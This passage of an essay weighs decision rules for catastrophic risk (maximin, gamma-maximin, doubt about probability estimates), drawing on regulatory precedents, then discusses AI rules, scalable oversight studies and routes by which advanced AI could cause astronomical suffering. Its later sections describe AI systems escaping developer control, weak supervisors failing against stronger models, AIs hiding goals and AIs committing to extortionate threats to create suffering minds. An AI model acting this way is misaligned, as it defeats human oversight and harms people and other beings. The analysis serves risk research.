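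A defender might instead compare the options' chances of catastrophe. Under one such rule, when both chances are above the threshold and one is sufficiently higher, the chooser must reject the riskier option. This handles the case of 1.1 in a million against one half. But Stewart, generalising a result of Martin Peterson's, proves that such a rule is inconsistent with even one exception, that is, one pair of options in which the much riskier one is acceptable. The proof is short, since the rule forbids exactly what the exception permits, but it shows how extreme the rule is. If building's chance of hell were sufficiently higher than pausing's, no number of cured diseases could justify building, even if both chances were only a few in a million.

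Perhaps maximin's defenders were wrong to rest their case on missing probabilities. Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, distinguishes two reasons for focusing on the worst case. One is *ambiguity aversion*, deciding pessimistically when sharp probabilities are unavailable. The other is *risk avoidance*, the view that worse scenarios deserve more attention even when their probabilities are known. Buchak argues that risk avoidance is the better foundation for precaution. Someone who accepts this need not object if a cutoff brings probabilities back.

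This answer is good for a cautious person but less good for a follower of maximin. Under a rule like the one Buchak recommends for climate policy, which gives worse outcomes extra weight but still gives the others some, a hell with a probability of one half would normally count for far more than one with a probability of 1.1 in a million. Someone who accepts probabilities but still considers only the worst case can't say that the more probable hell counts for more.

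### Using ranges of probability

Bounded uncertainty lies between exact probabilities and none: the chooser knows only a range. Sunstein concedes that maximin can be too demanding when the whole range is low, such as a 0.02% to 0.05% chance of a terrible outcome. He also describes cases in which a range is enough to decide. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, officials should adopt it whatever the exact benefit. He calls this breakeven analysis.

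The same reasoning would break the tie between building and pausing if their ranges were far enough apart. Suppose the chance of hell were between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 under building, and between 1 in a billion and 1 in a million under pausing. Pausing would then carry the lower chance of hell, wherever in these ranges the true chances fell. But nobody has such clear-cut ranges for AI, and ranges that reflected our actual uncertainty would probably overlap.

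A rule called *gamma-maximin* can be used even when they do overlap. It is the second step of Stewart's two-step procedure, applied on its own. If *S* is the set of probability functions that the evidence doesn't exclude, the chooser takes the option *a* with the highest value of

min { EU(*a*, *P*) : *P* ∈ *S* }

where EU(*a*, *P*) is the expected utility of *a* if *P* gives the right probabilities. Maximin looks for the worst outcome, while gamma-maximin looks for the worst average over outcomes.

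Stewart points out that maximising expected utility and maximin are the two extremes of gamma-maximin. If *S* contains only one probability function, gamma-maximin is the same as maximising expected utility. If *S* contains every possible probability function, then for each option it includes one that makes the worst outcome certain. The option's lowest expected utility is then the value of that outcome, so gamma-maximin becomes maximin. Stewart offers this as a link between maximin and standard decision theory for critics such as Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches, who complained that the two have nothing in common.

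In the invented example used earlier for leximin, a limit on the chance of one hell was enough to break the tie. The chooser may instead have limits for both. Building and pausing are worth −100 and −2 if advanced AI would turn cruel, −10 and −100 if a pause would bring a lasting tyranny, and +10 and +1 otherwise. Let *p* be the probability of a cruel AI and *q* the probability of the tyranny. Then

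- expected utility of building = 10 − 110*p* − 20*q*
- expected utility of pausing = 1 − 3*p* − 101*q*

Suppose the evidence shows that *p* and *q* are each at least 1%, so that hell remains possible under both options, and also sets an upper limit on each. Both expected utilities are lowest when *p* and *q* are at their upper limits:

| Upper limit on *p* | Upper limit on *q* | Building's lowest | Pausing's lowest | Gamma-maximin favours |
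|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 4.1 | −1.17 | Building |
| 20% | 2% | −12.4 | −1.62 | Pausing |

Plain maximin gives a tie in both rows, because each option's worst outcome is still −100. Gamma-maximin breaks the tie without removing any outcomes. It also avoids the harder charge, because a small change in the upper limit on *q* doesn't make an option's lowest expected utility jump. If that limit rose from 0.9 in a million to 1.1 in a million, pausing's lowest expected utility would fall by about 0.00002.

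The upper limits replace the cutoff, so the chooser now has to exclude probability functions instead of outcomes. Someone must still defend a limit of 5% against one of 20%, and the table shows that the verdict can depend on which is used. Gamma-maximin also requires the chooser to measure how good or bad each outcome is, whereas maximin requires only a ranking from worst to best. If hell is worth −100 million instead of −100, then with limits of 5% and 2%, building's lowest expected utility is about −5 million and pausing's is about −2 million, so the verdict in the first row switches to pausing. It can switch back if the chooser is persuaded that hell under pausing would be even worse.

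Even so, gamma-maximin seems the most promising way to keep some of maximin's caution. It uses whatever information about likelihood the evidence supports and assumes no more. But anyone who uses it to argue for pausing or building AI still has to make claims about how likely the outcomes are.

### When the probability itself is in doubt

An upper limit is only as reliable as the argument for it. In *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, Carter and Peterson (2014) use this point to raise a puzzle for anyone who wants to ignore small risks. Suppose a scientist estimates that a substance has a 1 in a billion chance of giving someone cancer, but there is only a 1% chance that this estimate is correct. Ignoring the risk would be ridiculous, since the true chance could be much higher, but it is hard to find a rule that explains why we shouldn't ignore it.

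The obvious rule, multiplying the two probabilities, gets the effect of doubt backwards. One per cent of 1 in a billion is 1 in 100 billion, so the less anyone trusts the estimate, the smaller the risk appears. Multiplying the chance that the substance is safe by 1% would instead make the substance look less safe, but Carter and Peterson think it is ad hoc to choose this calculation just because it gives the desired answer.

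The alternative is to keep the two probabilities separate and set a threshold for each. Suppose people may ignore a risk only if they estimate its chance at below 1 in a million and are at least 95% confident in the estimate. They may then ignore a risk estimated at 0.99 in a million with 95.1% confidence, but not one estimated at 1 in a trillion with 94.9% confidence, even though the second risk is about a million times smaller and the confidence levels barely differ. Carter and Peterson also ask why anyone should stop at two probabilities, since people can be unsure how confident to be.

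Hopster defends multiplication. He thinks doubt seems to call for more caution because people start imagining a worse outcome than the one under discussion. In his example, scientists first estimate that the North Sea will rise by at most a metre this century, and doubts about that estimate are a reason to plan for more. But if the scientists have already allowed for those doubts and settled on two metres as the worst realistic case, weaker evidence for a two-metre rise makes it less likely to be a real possibility, and so a weaker reason for precaution.

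Hopster is right about evidence that a danger exists. But Carter and Peterson's scientist has evidence that a danger is *small*, and the outcome in their example is always one case of cancer. Doubt is reassuring when it concerns evidence that a danger exists, but not when it concerns evidence that the danger is small. If one number had to represent both kinds of doubt, no rule for combining it with the estimate could work.

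### What if the safety argument is wrong?

A formula from ordinary probability theory deals with both kinds of doubt. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. This is really the probability if the report's argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the proposition that the argument is sound. Then

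Pr(*X*) = Pr(*X* | *A*) × Pr(*A*) + Pr(*X* | not *A*) × Pr(not *A*)

Carter and Peterson's multiplication includes only the first term of this sum. The second term covers what happens if the argument is wrong, and for very small risks it is usually the larger. Suppose a report on AI puts the chance of hell at 1 in a billion, the argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the chance of hell if it is wrong is 1 in 1,000. The first term is just under 1 in a billion and the second is 1 in 100,000, so the real risk is about 1 in 100,000, roughly 10,000 times the reported figure. Someone who ignores risks below 1 in a million would ignore hell based on the report, but would have to count it after doing the sum.

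The formula also applies to warnings. An argument might put the chance of a disaster at 10% but be as likely to be wrong as right. If the chance is only 0.1% when the argument is wrong, the total chance is about 5%. Here doubt about the argument lowers the estimated risk, as Hopster expected.

A 1% chance of error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues also distinguish three places where an argument can fail: its background theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test is an example of a model failure. Its American designers understood the underlying physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7,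 so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. If an argument has a 0.1% chance of failing in its theory, 1% in its model and 0.1% in its calculations, the chance of at least one failure is about 1.2%.

This limits how improbable a single argument can show anything to be. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist once put the chance of a particle collider causing a black-hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰, and objects that the chance of a mistake in such an estimate is much larger than the estimate itself. Lower thresholds are therefore harder to use. With Monton's threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion, if the argument for safety has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, people could ignore a hell only if its chance would still be below about 1 in 2 trillion were the argument wrong.

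Further independent arguments can lower the floor. If three such arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is only 1 in a billion. Independence is hard to achieve for AI. For example, three studies that all assume computer programs can't suffer would all fail if that assumption were false.

Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that where there is no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the expected losses balance. A follower of maximin can't give this reply, because maximin doesn't use expected losses. If any risk above zero counts, dropping the pencil and holding on to it tie under maximin.

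Under this reply, much still depends on plausibility. In the AI example, the result came almost entirely from the 1 in 1,000 chance of hell if the report was wrong, the figure with the least evidence behind it. Choosing that figure requires judging whether hell could credibly come about if the report's reasoning fails. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 for both building and pausing, and the arguments for their safety are equally fallible, then hell's probability exceeds a threshold of 1 in a million under both options, and maximin again ranks them equally.

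## How have regulators and scientists decided that a catastrophe was too remote to count?

Regulators and scientists have had to decide which dangers to ignore. Their best-documented decisions concern cosmetics, animal feed, the first atomic bomb and particle colliders. None of these cases involved astronomical suffering, but the last two raised the possibility of ending all life on Earth.

### A cancer risk of 1 in 19 billion

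American agencies routinely use numerical thresholds, but the thresholds differ. According to Adler, the Environmental Protection Agency does not require anyone to clean up an old waste site if it adds less than 1 in a million to a person's lifetime risk of cancer. The workplace safety agency ignores risks only when they are well below 1 in 1,000.

In 1986 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to use 1 in a million as a cutoff where the law gave no number. It approved two dyes for cosmetics, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, although both had caused cancer in laboratory animals. Government scientists had put the lifetime cancer risk at most at 1 in 19 billion for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million for the red one. The Delaney Clause, part of a 1960 statute, barred the FDA from approving any colour additive that it found "to induce cancer in man or animal", but the agency claimed an inherent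 power to make exceptions for trivial risks.

The consumer group Public Citizen sued and won on appeal in the D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987). The court accepted that the risks were trivial. Someone who ate one peanut every 250 days, with the permitted level of aflatoxin (a poison made by mould), would run nine times the risk posed by the red dye. The judges still ruled, "with some reluctance", that the clause had no de minimis exception, because Congress had been alarmed about cancer and had seen little value in dyes. A trade association asked the Supreme Court to take the case, but the US Department of Justice opposed the request in *Cosmetic, Toiletry and Fragrance Association v. Public Citizen* (1988), and the ruling stood.

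The FDA's threshold therefore failed for a legal reason. The judges recognized that having no threshold could make people less safe, since a manufacturer who could not use a dye with a 1 in 20 million risk of cancer might switch to one with a 1 in 10 million risk of another fatal illness. They also doubted that the exception saved the FDA any effort, since it could call the risks trivial only after animal tests and a full risk assessment. Lundgren and Stefánsson had the same doubt about thresholds in general.

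The FDA's figures are also for the risk to one person. Both dyes passed the same test, but if all of the roughly 240 million Americans of the time had faced the worst-case risk, the orange dye would have caused about 0.01 cancers and the red dye about 27.

Even the Delaney Clause's absolute rule depended on whether officials applied it to a whole dye or to each chemical in it. Another dye, Green No. 5, contained an impurity that caused cancer in animals, but the dye as a whole did not. The FDA applied the clause to the whole dye and approved it, and the Sixth Circuit upheld the approval in *Scott v. Food and Drug Administration* (1984). If the FDA had applied the clause to the impurity, it would have had to ban the dye.

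### Hypothetical risks in the European courts

European judges have used a standard of evidence instead of a number. In December 1998 the Council of the European Union banned four antibiotics that farmers used to make animals grow faster. It feared that bacteria in livestock would become resistant to the drugs and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people. Pfizer, the only producer of one of the four, asked the EU's Court of First Instance to annul the ban. The EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, where the concern began, and thought a full risk assessment would need better data.

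The court ruled against Pfizer in September 2002. It held that authorities may not act on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture" (Segnana 2002, *The Precautionary Principle*), but that they need not wait for conclusive evidence that a danger is real. The Council had relied on several studies of how resistance spreads, and the court allowed it to consider a Danish experiment on live rats as well. In 2006 the EU extended the ban to all antibiotics used as growth promoters.

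The court upheld action against an unproven risk, although the case is best known for rejecting hypothetical ones. The standard resembles Steel's requirement of a scientifically plausible mechanism. Experts must first assess the evidence, and the court wanted them to be independent and open about their reasoning. Elected authorities then decide how much risk society should accept.

An earlier order in the same dispute used a lower standard. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, a judge refused in 1999 to suspend the ban while the case continued, because nobody could rule out the transfer of resistance and the consequences would be very serious. This standard comes close to counting every possibility that nobody has refuted. It may be sensible for a temporary measure, which officials can reverse if the evidence proves weak, but it would count many more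 AI disasters than the standard in the final judgment.

### Could an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the fear that an atomic bomb might set the air on fire. The heat of the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing heat that would make more nuclei fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. This could happen only if fusion produced energy faster than the hot air lost it as radiation.

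Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at the Los Alamos laboratory, calculated that the bomb would not create a high enough temperature or pressure to ignite the atmosphere. But Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, point out that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. They write that scientists could not call ignition impossible on the evidence available when the first bomb exploded in July 1945.

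A 1946 report by Teller and two colleagues set out the reasoning. They estimated the fusion rate from the size of the nuclei and found that air at any temperature would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it. They still mentioned a "distant probability" that the fire might spread in some more complicated way, and recommended further work. In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge built an accelerator to measure the fusion rates and found that nitrogen fuses even less readily than the report had assumed. The argument from mechanism held up well, but the best evidence for it came after the test.

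In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an account of a conversation with Arthur Compton, who had led the project's laboratory in Chicago. According to the passage reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, but calculations had put it slightly lower. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

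The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds it hard to see how any calculation could have produced either number, since the 1946 report contains no probability. Kent asked Bethe, who replied through a colleague that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe had earlier written that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". But Compton never corrected Buck's article, so Kent infers that Compton probably did regard a risk of about three in a million as the most he could accept. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of that size means an expected loss of roughly 7,000 lives.

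Compton's reported reasoning is maximin with a threshold. He also told Buck that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. The worst outcome of stopping was Nazi rule, and the worst outcome of continuing was extinction. Maximin therefore favoured stopping if extinction counted as possible and continuing if it did not, so the decision depended on a figure he seems to have invented. Someone who thought endless slavery worse than extinction would have continued either way.

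### The safety of particle colliders

In 1999 physicists reviewed the safety of a new collider at Brookhaven, near New York, that would smash gold nuclei together. They looked most closely at the risk of creating a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of itself. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, argued that a disaster required four separate conditions, each unlikely. For example, the strangelet would need a negative electric charge, but theory strongly suggested a positive one.

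They also used natural collisions as evidence about another feared disaster, that a collision might tip empty space into a different state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything. Cosmic rays had already caused about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions close enough for us to have felt the effects, and the collider would add about 2 × 10¹¹. Dividing the second number by the first gives an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the risk.

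The limits for strangelets were much weaker, because they depended on how strangelets form and how fast they travel. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, obtained another limit from the rate at which stars explode. Kent multiplied such limits by a world population of six billion:

| Source of the limit | Highest risk over ten years | Expected deaths at that risk |
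|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and colleagues, favourable assumptions | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Dar and colleagues, main result | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Jaffe and colleagues, cautious assumptions | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Jaffe and colleagues, most cautious assumptions | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |

These are upper limits, and the real risk could be zero. But the scientists had treated them as more reassuring than they were. The first version of the Brookhaven review described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", a phrase removed after Kent objected. Dar and colleagues wrote that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. If each of the 50 million ten-year periods in that time carried the highest risk their limit allowed, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point would be about 63%.

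Kent argued that society should agree on an acceptable risk before anyone proposes an experiment. Even if future generations were given no weight, the risk of global catastrophe would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁵ a year to be consistent with radiation policy. None of the strangelet limits is nearly that low, so anyone who accepted Kent's standard would have to rely on the argument from mechanism.

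Jaffe and colleagues declined to say what risk would be acceptable, and concluded that well-established physics ruled out the disasters they studied. They admitted that "no limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions", which is the problem with counting every conceivable outcome. They avoided it by not counting outcomes that required physical laws to break down in bizarre ways.

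Arguments from mechanism can fail too. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could create a black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* describes how two teams showed in 2001 that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), then under construction near Geneva, could create one under certain assumptions. A 2003 safety report concluded that any such black hole would quickly evaporate. The next year a respected physicist questioned the theory that black holes evaporate, which no experiment had confirmed.

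The next review therefore included arguments that would work even if black holes did not evaporate. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that cosmic rays had already caused collisions on Earth equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. But a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might pass straight through the planet, while one made in the collider could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues answered that charged black holes would stop inside the Earth anyway, and that neutral ones would stop inside very dense stars, which have survived. The stars are also better evidence than the Earth because nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed.

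The five reviewers of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat". The LHC has since run without harm, as they predicted, though a few years of safe operation would be likely even if the risk were 1 in 1,000. Four of the reviewers worked at CERN, which owns the collider, and one of them later called such reviews a "foregone conclusion". This doesn't make their physics wrong, but a court that applied the *Pfizer* standard might have asked for more independent advice.

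### Which of these standards could work for AI?

To use the same standards for AI, people would need evidence of the same kind:

| Decision | What it relied on | What AI would need |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic dyes | A number: risk below 1 in a million | Tests whose results convert into a rate of harm |
| Antibiotics in feed | A mechanism with scientific support | Scientific evidence for the main steps |
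| Igniting the atmosphere | A mechanism that physics excludes | A law that rules out the disaster |
| Destroying empty space | A number from past natural collisions | A long record of comparable AI systems |

The numerical methods are poorly suited to AI. Toxicologists can count tumours in rats and estimate people's exposure to a dye, but nobody knows how to convert an AI system's behaviour in tests into a probability of astronomical suffering. There is also no natural record of superhuman AI comparable to the billions of years in which cosmic rays have hit the Moon without destroying it.

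The atmospheric calculation is also hard to imitate for AI. It worked because a single comparison of energy gained and energy lost covered every way the fire could spread by simple heating. Physical limits on energy and matter may restrict how much suffering an AI system could cause, but no known physical law prevents people from losing control of one.

The *Pfizer* standard is the most useful of the four, because researchers can test individual steps without estimating the probability of the whole chain. They can check in a laboratory whether an AI system hides its goals, much as the Danish scientists studied resistance in rats. Under Hansson's demand for symmetry, the same standard would also apply to the dangers of a pause.

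### Which catastrophes do AI rules cover?

In early 2025, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden complained in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that existing AI rules covered matters such as privacy and consumer safety but not human extinction. They argue that international law obliges states to address that danger, partly because experts generally agree that its probability is above zero. But the dangers of pausing AI would also meet a standard of above-zero probability.

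Later that year, the EU and California both adopted rules that cover loss of control. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to assess four dangers in particular: help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. They must estimate how probable and severe each danger is, but may do so in words. The code sets no probability below which they can ignore a danger.

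California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of several listed kinds of conduct, such as helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The law sets a minimum size for the harm but no minimum probability. It requires only that the risk be "foreseeable", which is a plausibility cutoff, and "material", which is hardly more precise.

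Companies' frameworks use similar tests. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it can identify a causal pathway to severe harm, such as thousands of deaths. It must also be able to measure the relevant capability, and the harm must be new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The measurement requirement is a more troubling cutoff than the requirement for a causal mechanism, because a danger can be real even if nobody has found a way to test for it.

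None of these three documents names astronomical suffering. SB 53 would cover a system that escaped control and tormented billions of people, but in the same category as an escape that killed 51. The law counts only people, so suffering in computer programs would not add to its total. The EU code comes closest, because its longer list of risks to consider includes "non-human welfare", though it specifies no scale.

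This hardly matters for most regulatory purposes, since a company that prevents loss of control also prevents whatever might follow. But it matters a great deal for maximin, which requires knowing whether the worst result of losing control is extinction or something worse. These rules also cover only the dangers of developing and using AI, so anyone who took the possibility set from them would have no list of the dangers of pausing.

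### A Compton constant for AI

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark urged AI companies to follow Compton's supposed example and calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a highly advanced AI system. He said it was not enough for companies to feel good about their chances.

Tegmark and three colleagues attempted part of the calculation in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They studied a plan in which weaker, trusted AI systems supervise stronger ones, and measured how the chance of success depends on the difference in ability. They used four games, including a debate and an exercise in finding hidden flaws in computer code. When the stronger system had a 400-point Elo advantage, enough for a chess player to win about ten games in eleven, they estimated that supervision would succeed 52% of the time in the debate game and 14% or less in the other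 three. Tegmark's own estimate of the Compton constant is above 90%.

Publishing such estimates would at least let outsiders examine the assumptions, which nobody could do with Compton's figure. But extrapolating from the games to the real world is a large step, because it requires assuming that supervising a powerful system resembles these games and that no other safeguard would work when supervision fails. The 1946 physicists had a theory of which conditions would start a fire, but no equivalent theory exists for AI.

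A Compton constant would also leave open whether astronomical suffering is likely enough to count, because losing control of AI need not lead to it. Suppose the chance of losing control is 90% and the cutoff is 1 in a million. Astronomical suffering would then fall below the cutoff only if its probability after a loss of control were less than about 1.1 in a million. Whether it did would depend almost entirely on this second probability, which the Compton constant does not include.

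### Dangers that nobody has listed

Each of these methods begins with a danger that somebody has already described. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that this requirement is the main difficulty with advanced AI. Drug regulators know what liver damage looks like and need to find out how often a drug causes it. With AI, some of the possible harms have not occurred to anyone, so nobody can assign them a probability. This is ignorance rather than Knightian uncertainty, in which the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are not.

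They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. They propose moving events from the third group to the second by having one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, the government asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and specified the street corner, time and wind speed.

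Having different people write the scenarios and decide how much they count is a good defence against each side inventing ever worse scenarios. Requiring detail also helps, because a writer who has to explain how an AI system obtains its computers and why nobody switches it off gives the underwriters specific claims to check.

However, the proposal is better suited to estimating expected losses than to applying maximin. Underwriters can improve an estimate of the average loss by adding scenarios, even if the list is never complete. A follower of maximin needs to know whether the list is missing something worse, and underwriters could price a thousand scenarios without finding that out.

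## Which routes to mass suffering are credible if advanced AI is built?

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival, rejected maximin because he thought human extinction was the worst case whatever we do. Maximin would then favour whatever we would enjoy most before going extinct, so we should all start "partying as if there were no tomorrow". Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, reply that some outcomes would be worse than extinction, and that maximin rightly tells us to avoid them. To apply this reply to AI, we need to know how building AI could lead to such an outcome.

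Sotala and Gloor cite estimates that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds and that humanity could eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. If even a small fraction of those minds lived hellish lives, the suffering would be astronomical.

But astronomical suffering isn't always worse than extinction. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), Althaus and Gloor imagine a future with 10²⁵ unhappy beings and 10³⁵ happy ones, or about one unhappy being in every 10 billion. Someone who thinks happiness can make up for suffering may prefer this future to an empty universe, but someone who thinks nothing can make up for torture will not. Sotala and Gloor therefore distinguish futures that merely contain astronomical suffering from futures in which unhappy lives outnumber happy ones over all of time. Even classical utilitarians, who count happiness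 and suffering equally, would always want to avoid the second kind.

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) classifies s-risks by cause. An *incidental* s-risk is a side effect of something that people or AI systems do for another purpose. An *agential* s-risk comes from someone who intends harm. A *natural* s-risk involves no powerful agent, as when wild animals suffer on many planets. Baumann finds natural s-risks the least worrying, because there is no sign of life elsewhere and little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering. The main routes from building AI are incidental or agential. Baumann calls his examples informed guesses and thinks they might together account for only a small fraction of the danger.

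### Can computer programs suffer?

Most of these routes require more victims than anything but software could easily supply, so they depend on whether a computer program can suffer. In *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, McClelland (2026) distinguishes two requirements for this: the program must be conscious, meaning there is something it is like to be it, and some of its experiences must feel bad. A being with only neutral experiences, which the philosopher David Chalmers calls a Vulcan, would be conscious but unable to suffer.

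Philosophers disagree about whether a program could meet the first requirement. Biological naturalists think consciousness is a biological phenomenon and doubt that a machine could have it. Computational functionalists think what a system is made of doesn't matter, so a machine might be conscious. Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues are closer to the second view in *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024), though they think today's AI systems are probably not conscious.

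Tests haven't settled the question. Different theories of consciousness imply different signs to look for, and nobody knows whether signs that indicate consciousness in animals also indicate it in machines. McClelland doubts that better tests will help much, because science has made so little progress in explaining why experience exists at all.

He is more hopeful about the second requirement. Sharks lack the cells needed to tell colours apart, so we can rule out colour experience in sharks without deciding whether they are conscious. Researchers might similarly show that an AI system has no states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious, in which case it couldn't suffer, whichever theory of consciousness is true. If they did find such states, they would know only that the system could suffer *if* it were conscious. Because this research couldn't confirm that any program suffers,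 anyone choosing between building and pausing AI will probably have to choose without knowing whether AI systems would suffer.

### Digital workers in a human economy

The simplest route could occur even if people remain in control of AI. If programs can suffer, people might create vast numbers of them for work, research or entertainment, and treat them as tools because hardly anyone believes they have feelings. Fernandez and colleagues compare four futures, according to whether advanced AI is conscious and whether society believes it is. They judge that the worst is the one where AI is conscious but society doesn't believe it.

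People have tolerated large-scale suffering when it was useful and they cared little about the victims. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* gives slavery and factory farming as examples. The number of land animals that people kill for meat each year rose from about 10 billion in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020. Even suffering on this scale is not an s-risk in Baumann's sense, which requires several orders of magnitude more suffering than exists now. A thousand times as many animals would be 70 trillion a year, a number that living animals could hardly reach on Earth, but software is easy to copy. Sotala and Gloor point out that a player of an ordinary computer game may kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents, and that in a future game the opponents might feel it.

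These precedents are weaker evidence about whether digital workers would suffer, because engineers decide how to build software, whereas animals could already feel pain before anyone farmed them. Baumann suggests that AI systems might learn more efficiently from both positive and negative signals than from positive ones alone, and that sufficiently complex learners might experience the negative signals as suffering. Bostrom has warned that anxious or unhappy minds could be the most productive. By contrast, the economist Robin Hanson expects hard-working digital minds to be generally happy, and the philosopher David Pearce has proposed minds that respond only to differences in how much pleasure they feel.

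DiGiovanni thinks this route is unlikely if it is very easy to design workers that don't suffer. If it is difficult, some owners won't make the effort. Nobody knows how difficult it is, and the evidence is weakest on this question. The route also requires people to stay indifferent for a very long time. Sotala and Gloor report the more optimistic view that people are usually lazy rather than cruel and will abandon a cruel practice once there is a cheaper alternative, just as machines have reduced the demand for forced labour.

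### An AI that doesn't care about suffering

Suppose developers lose control of an AI whose goals have nothing to do with anyone's welfare, and it gains enough power to take over the resources of many planets. To pursue its goals, it builds workers, factories and simulations, some of which can suffer, and it has no reason to prevent their suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2016 essay argues that such a system would create suffering minds "for even the slightest benefit".

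Sotala and Gloor describe two ways an advanced AI could cause mass suffering. It might build *suffering subroutines*, robots or programs that feel pain as they carry out its work. It might also run detailed simulations of conscious beings, which Bostrom calls *mind crime*. For example, it could simulate people to study their psychology and then delete them, or replay the evolution of life on Earth along with all the pain animals felt.

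Their main evidence is that pain evolved as a guide to animals' behaviour, which suggests that it may be the simplest way to guide behaviour. They also cite the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as running away, while positive ones encourage people to play, explore and build skills and friendships. An AI that needed obedient workers might find only the negative emotions useful.

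This is a weak basis for predicting what a superhuman engineer would do. Evolution could only modify animals that already existed, but an AI could design its workers from scratch. A smoke detector responds to danger and a spell-checker corrects errors, and neither seems to need feelings. An indifferent AI also has no reason to create more suffering than its work requires. Althaus and Gloor reply, fairly, that one use for suffering would be enough, because even a tiny share of a galaxy's resources could support a huge number of minds. But their reply holds only if pain is useful to a designer with so many alternatives.

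An AI with kinder goals might do the same thing. Bostrom once estimated that 10¹⁴ potential lives are lost for every second of delay in settling space. Sotala and Gloor point out that an AI built to maximise happiness, and convinced by this estimate, might send out robots that suffer because designing painless ones would take too long.

### Threats between AI systems

An AI could also cause mass suffering by carrying out a threat. If two powerful systems have different goals and one cares about preventing suffering, the other could threaten to create vast numbers of suffering minds unless it gets what it wants. Carrying out the threat after a refusal would waste resources, but a rational system might still commit to it in advance, because a threat is more effective if the system making it can't back down.

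DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, gives an example of how such commitments could go wrong. Two AI systems want the same resource, and each can create a successor bound to demand 60% of it. Each system needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may commit before either learns of the other's commitment. The demands add up to 120% and neither successor can give way, which leads to a conflict that both systems would have preferred to avoid.

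A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how parties bargain that leaves them all better off, whatever their original strategies. For example, they could agree to simulate a war and accept its result instead of fighting a real one. Another possibility is a *surrogate goal*. An AI that cares about suffering could create a successor that cares slightly more about preventing something harmless, such as the manufacture of useless metal cubes. Blackmailers would then threaten to make cubes, and nobody would be hurt if they carried out the threat.

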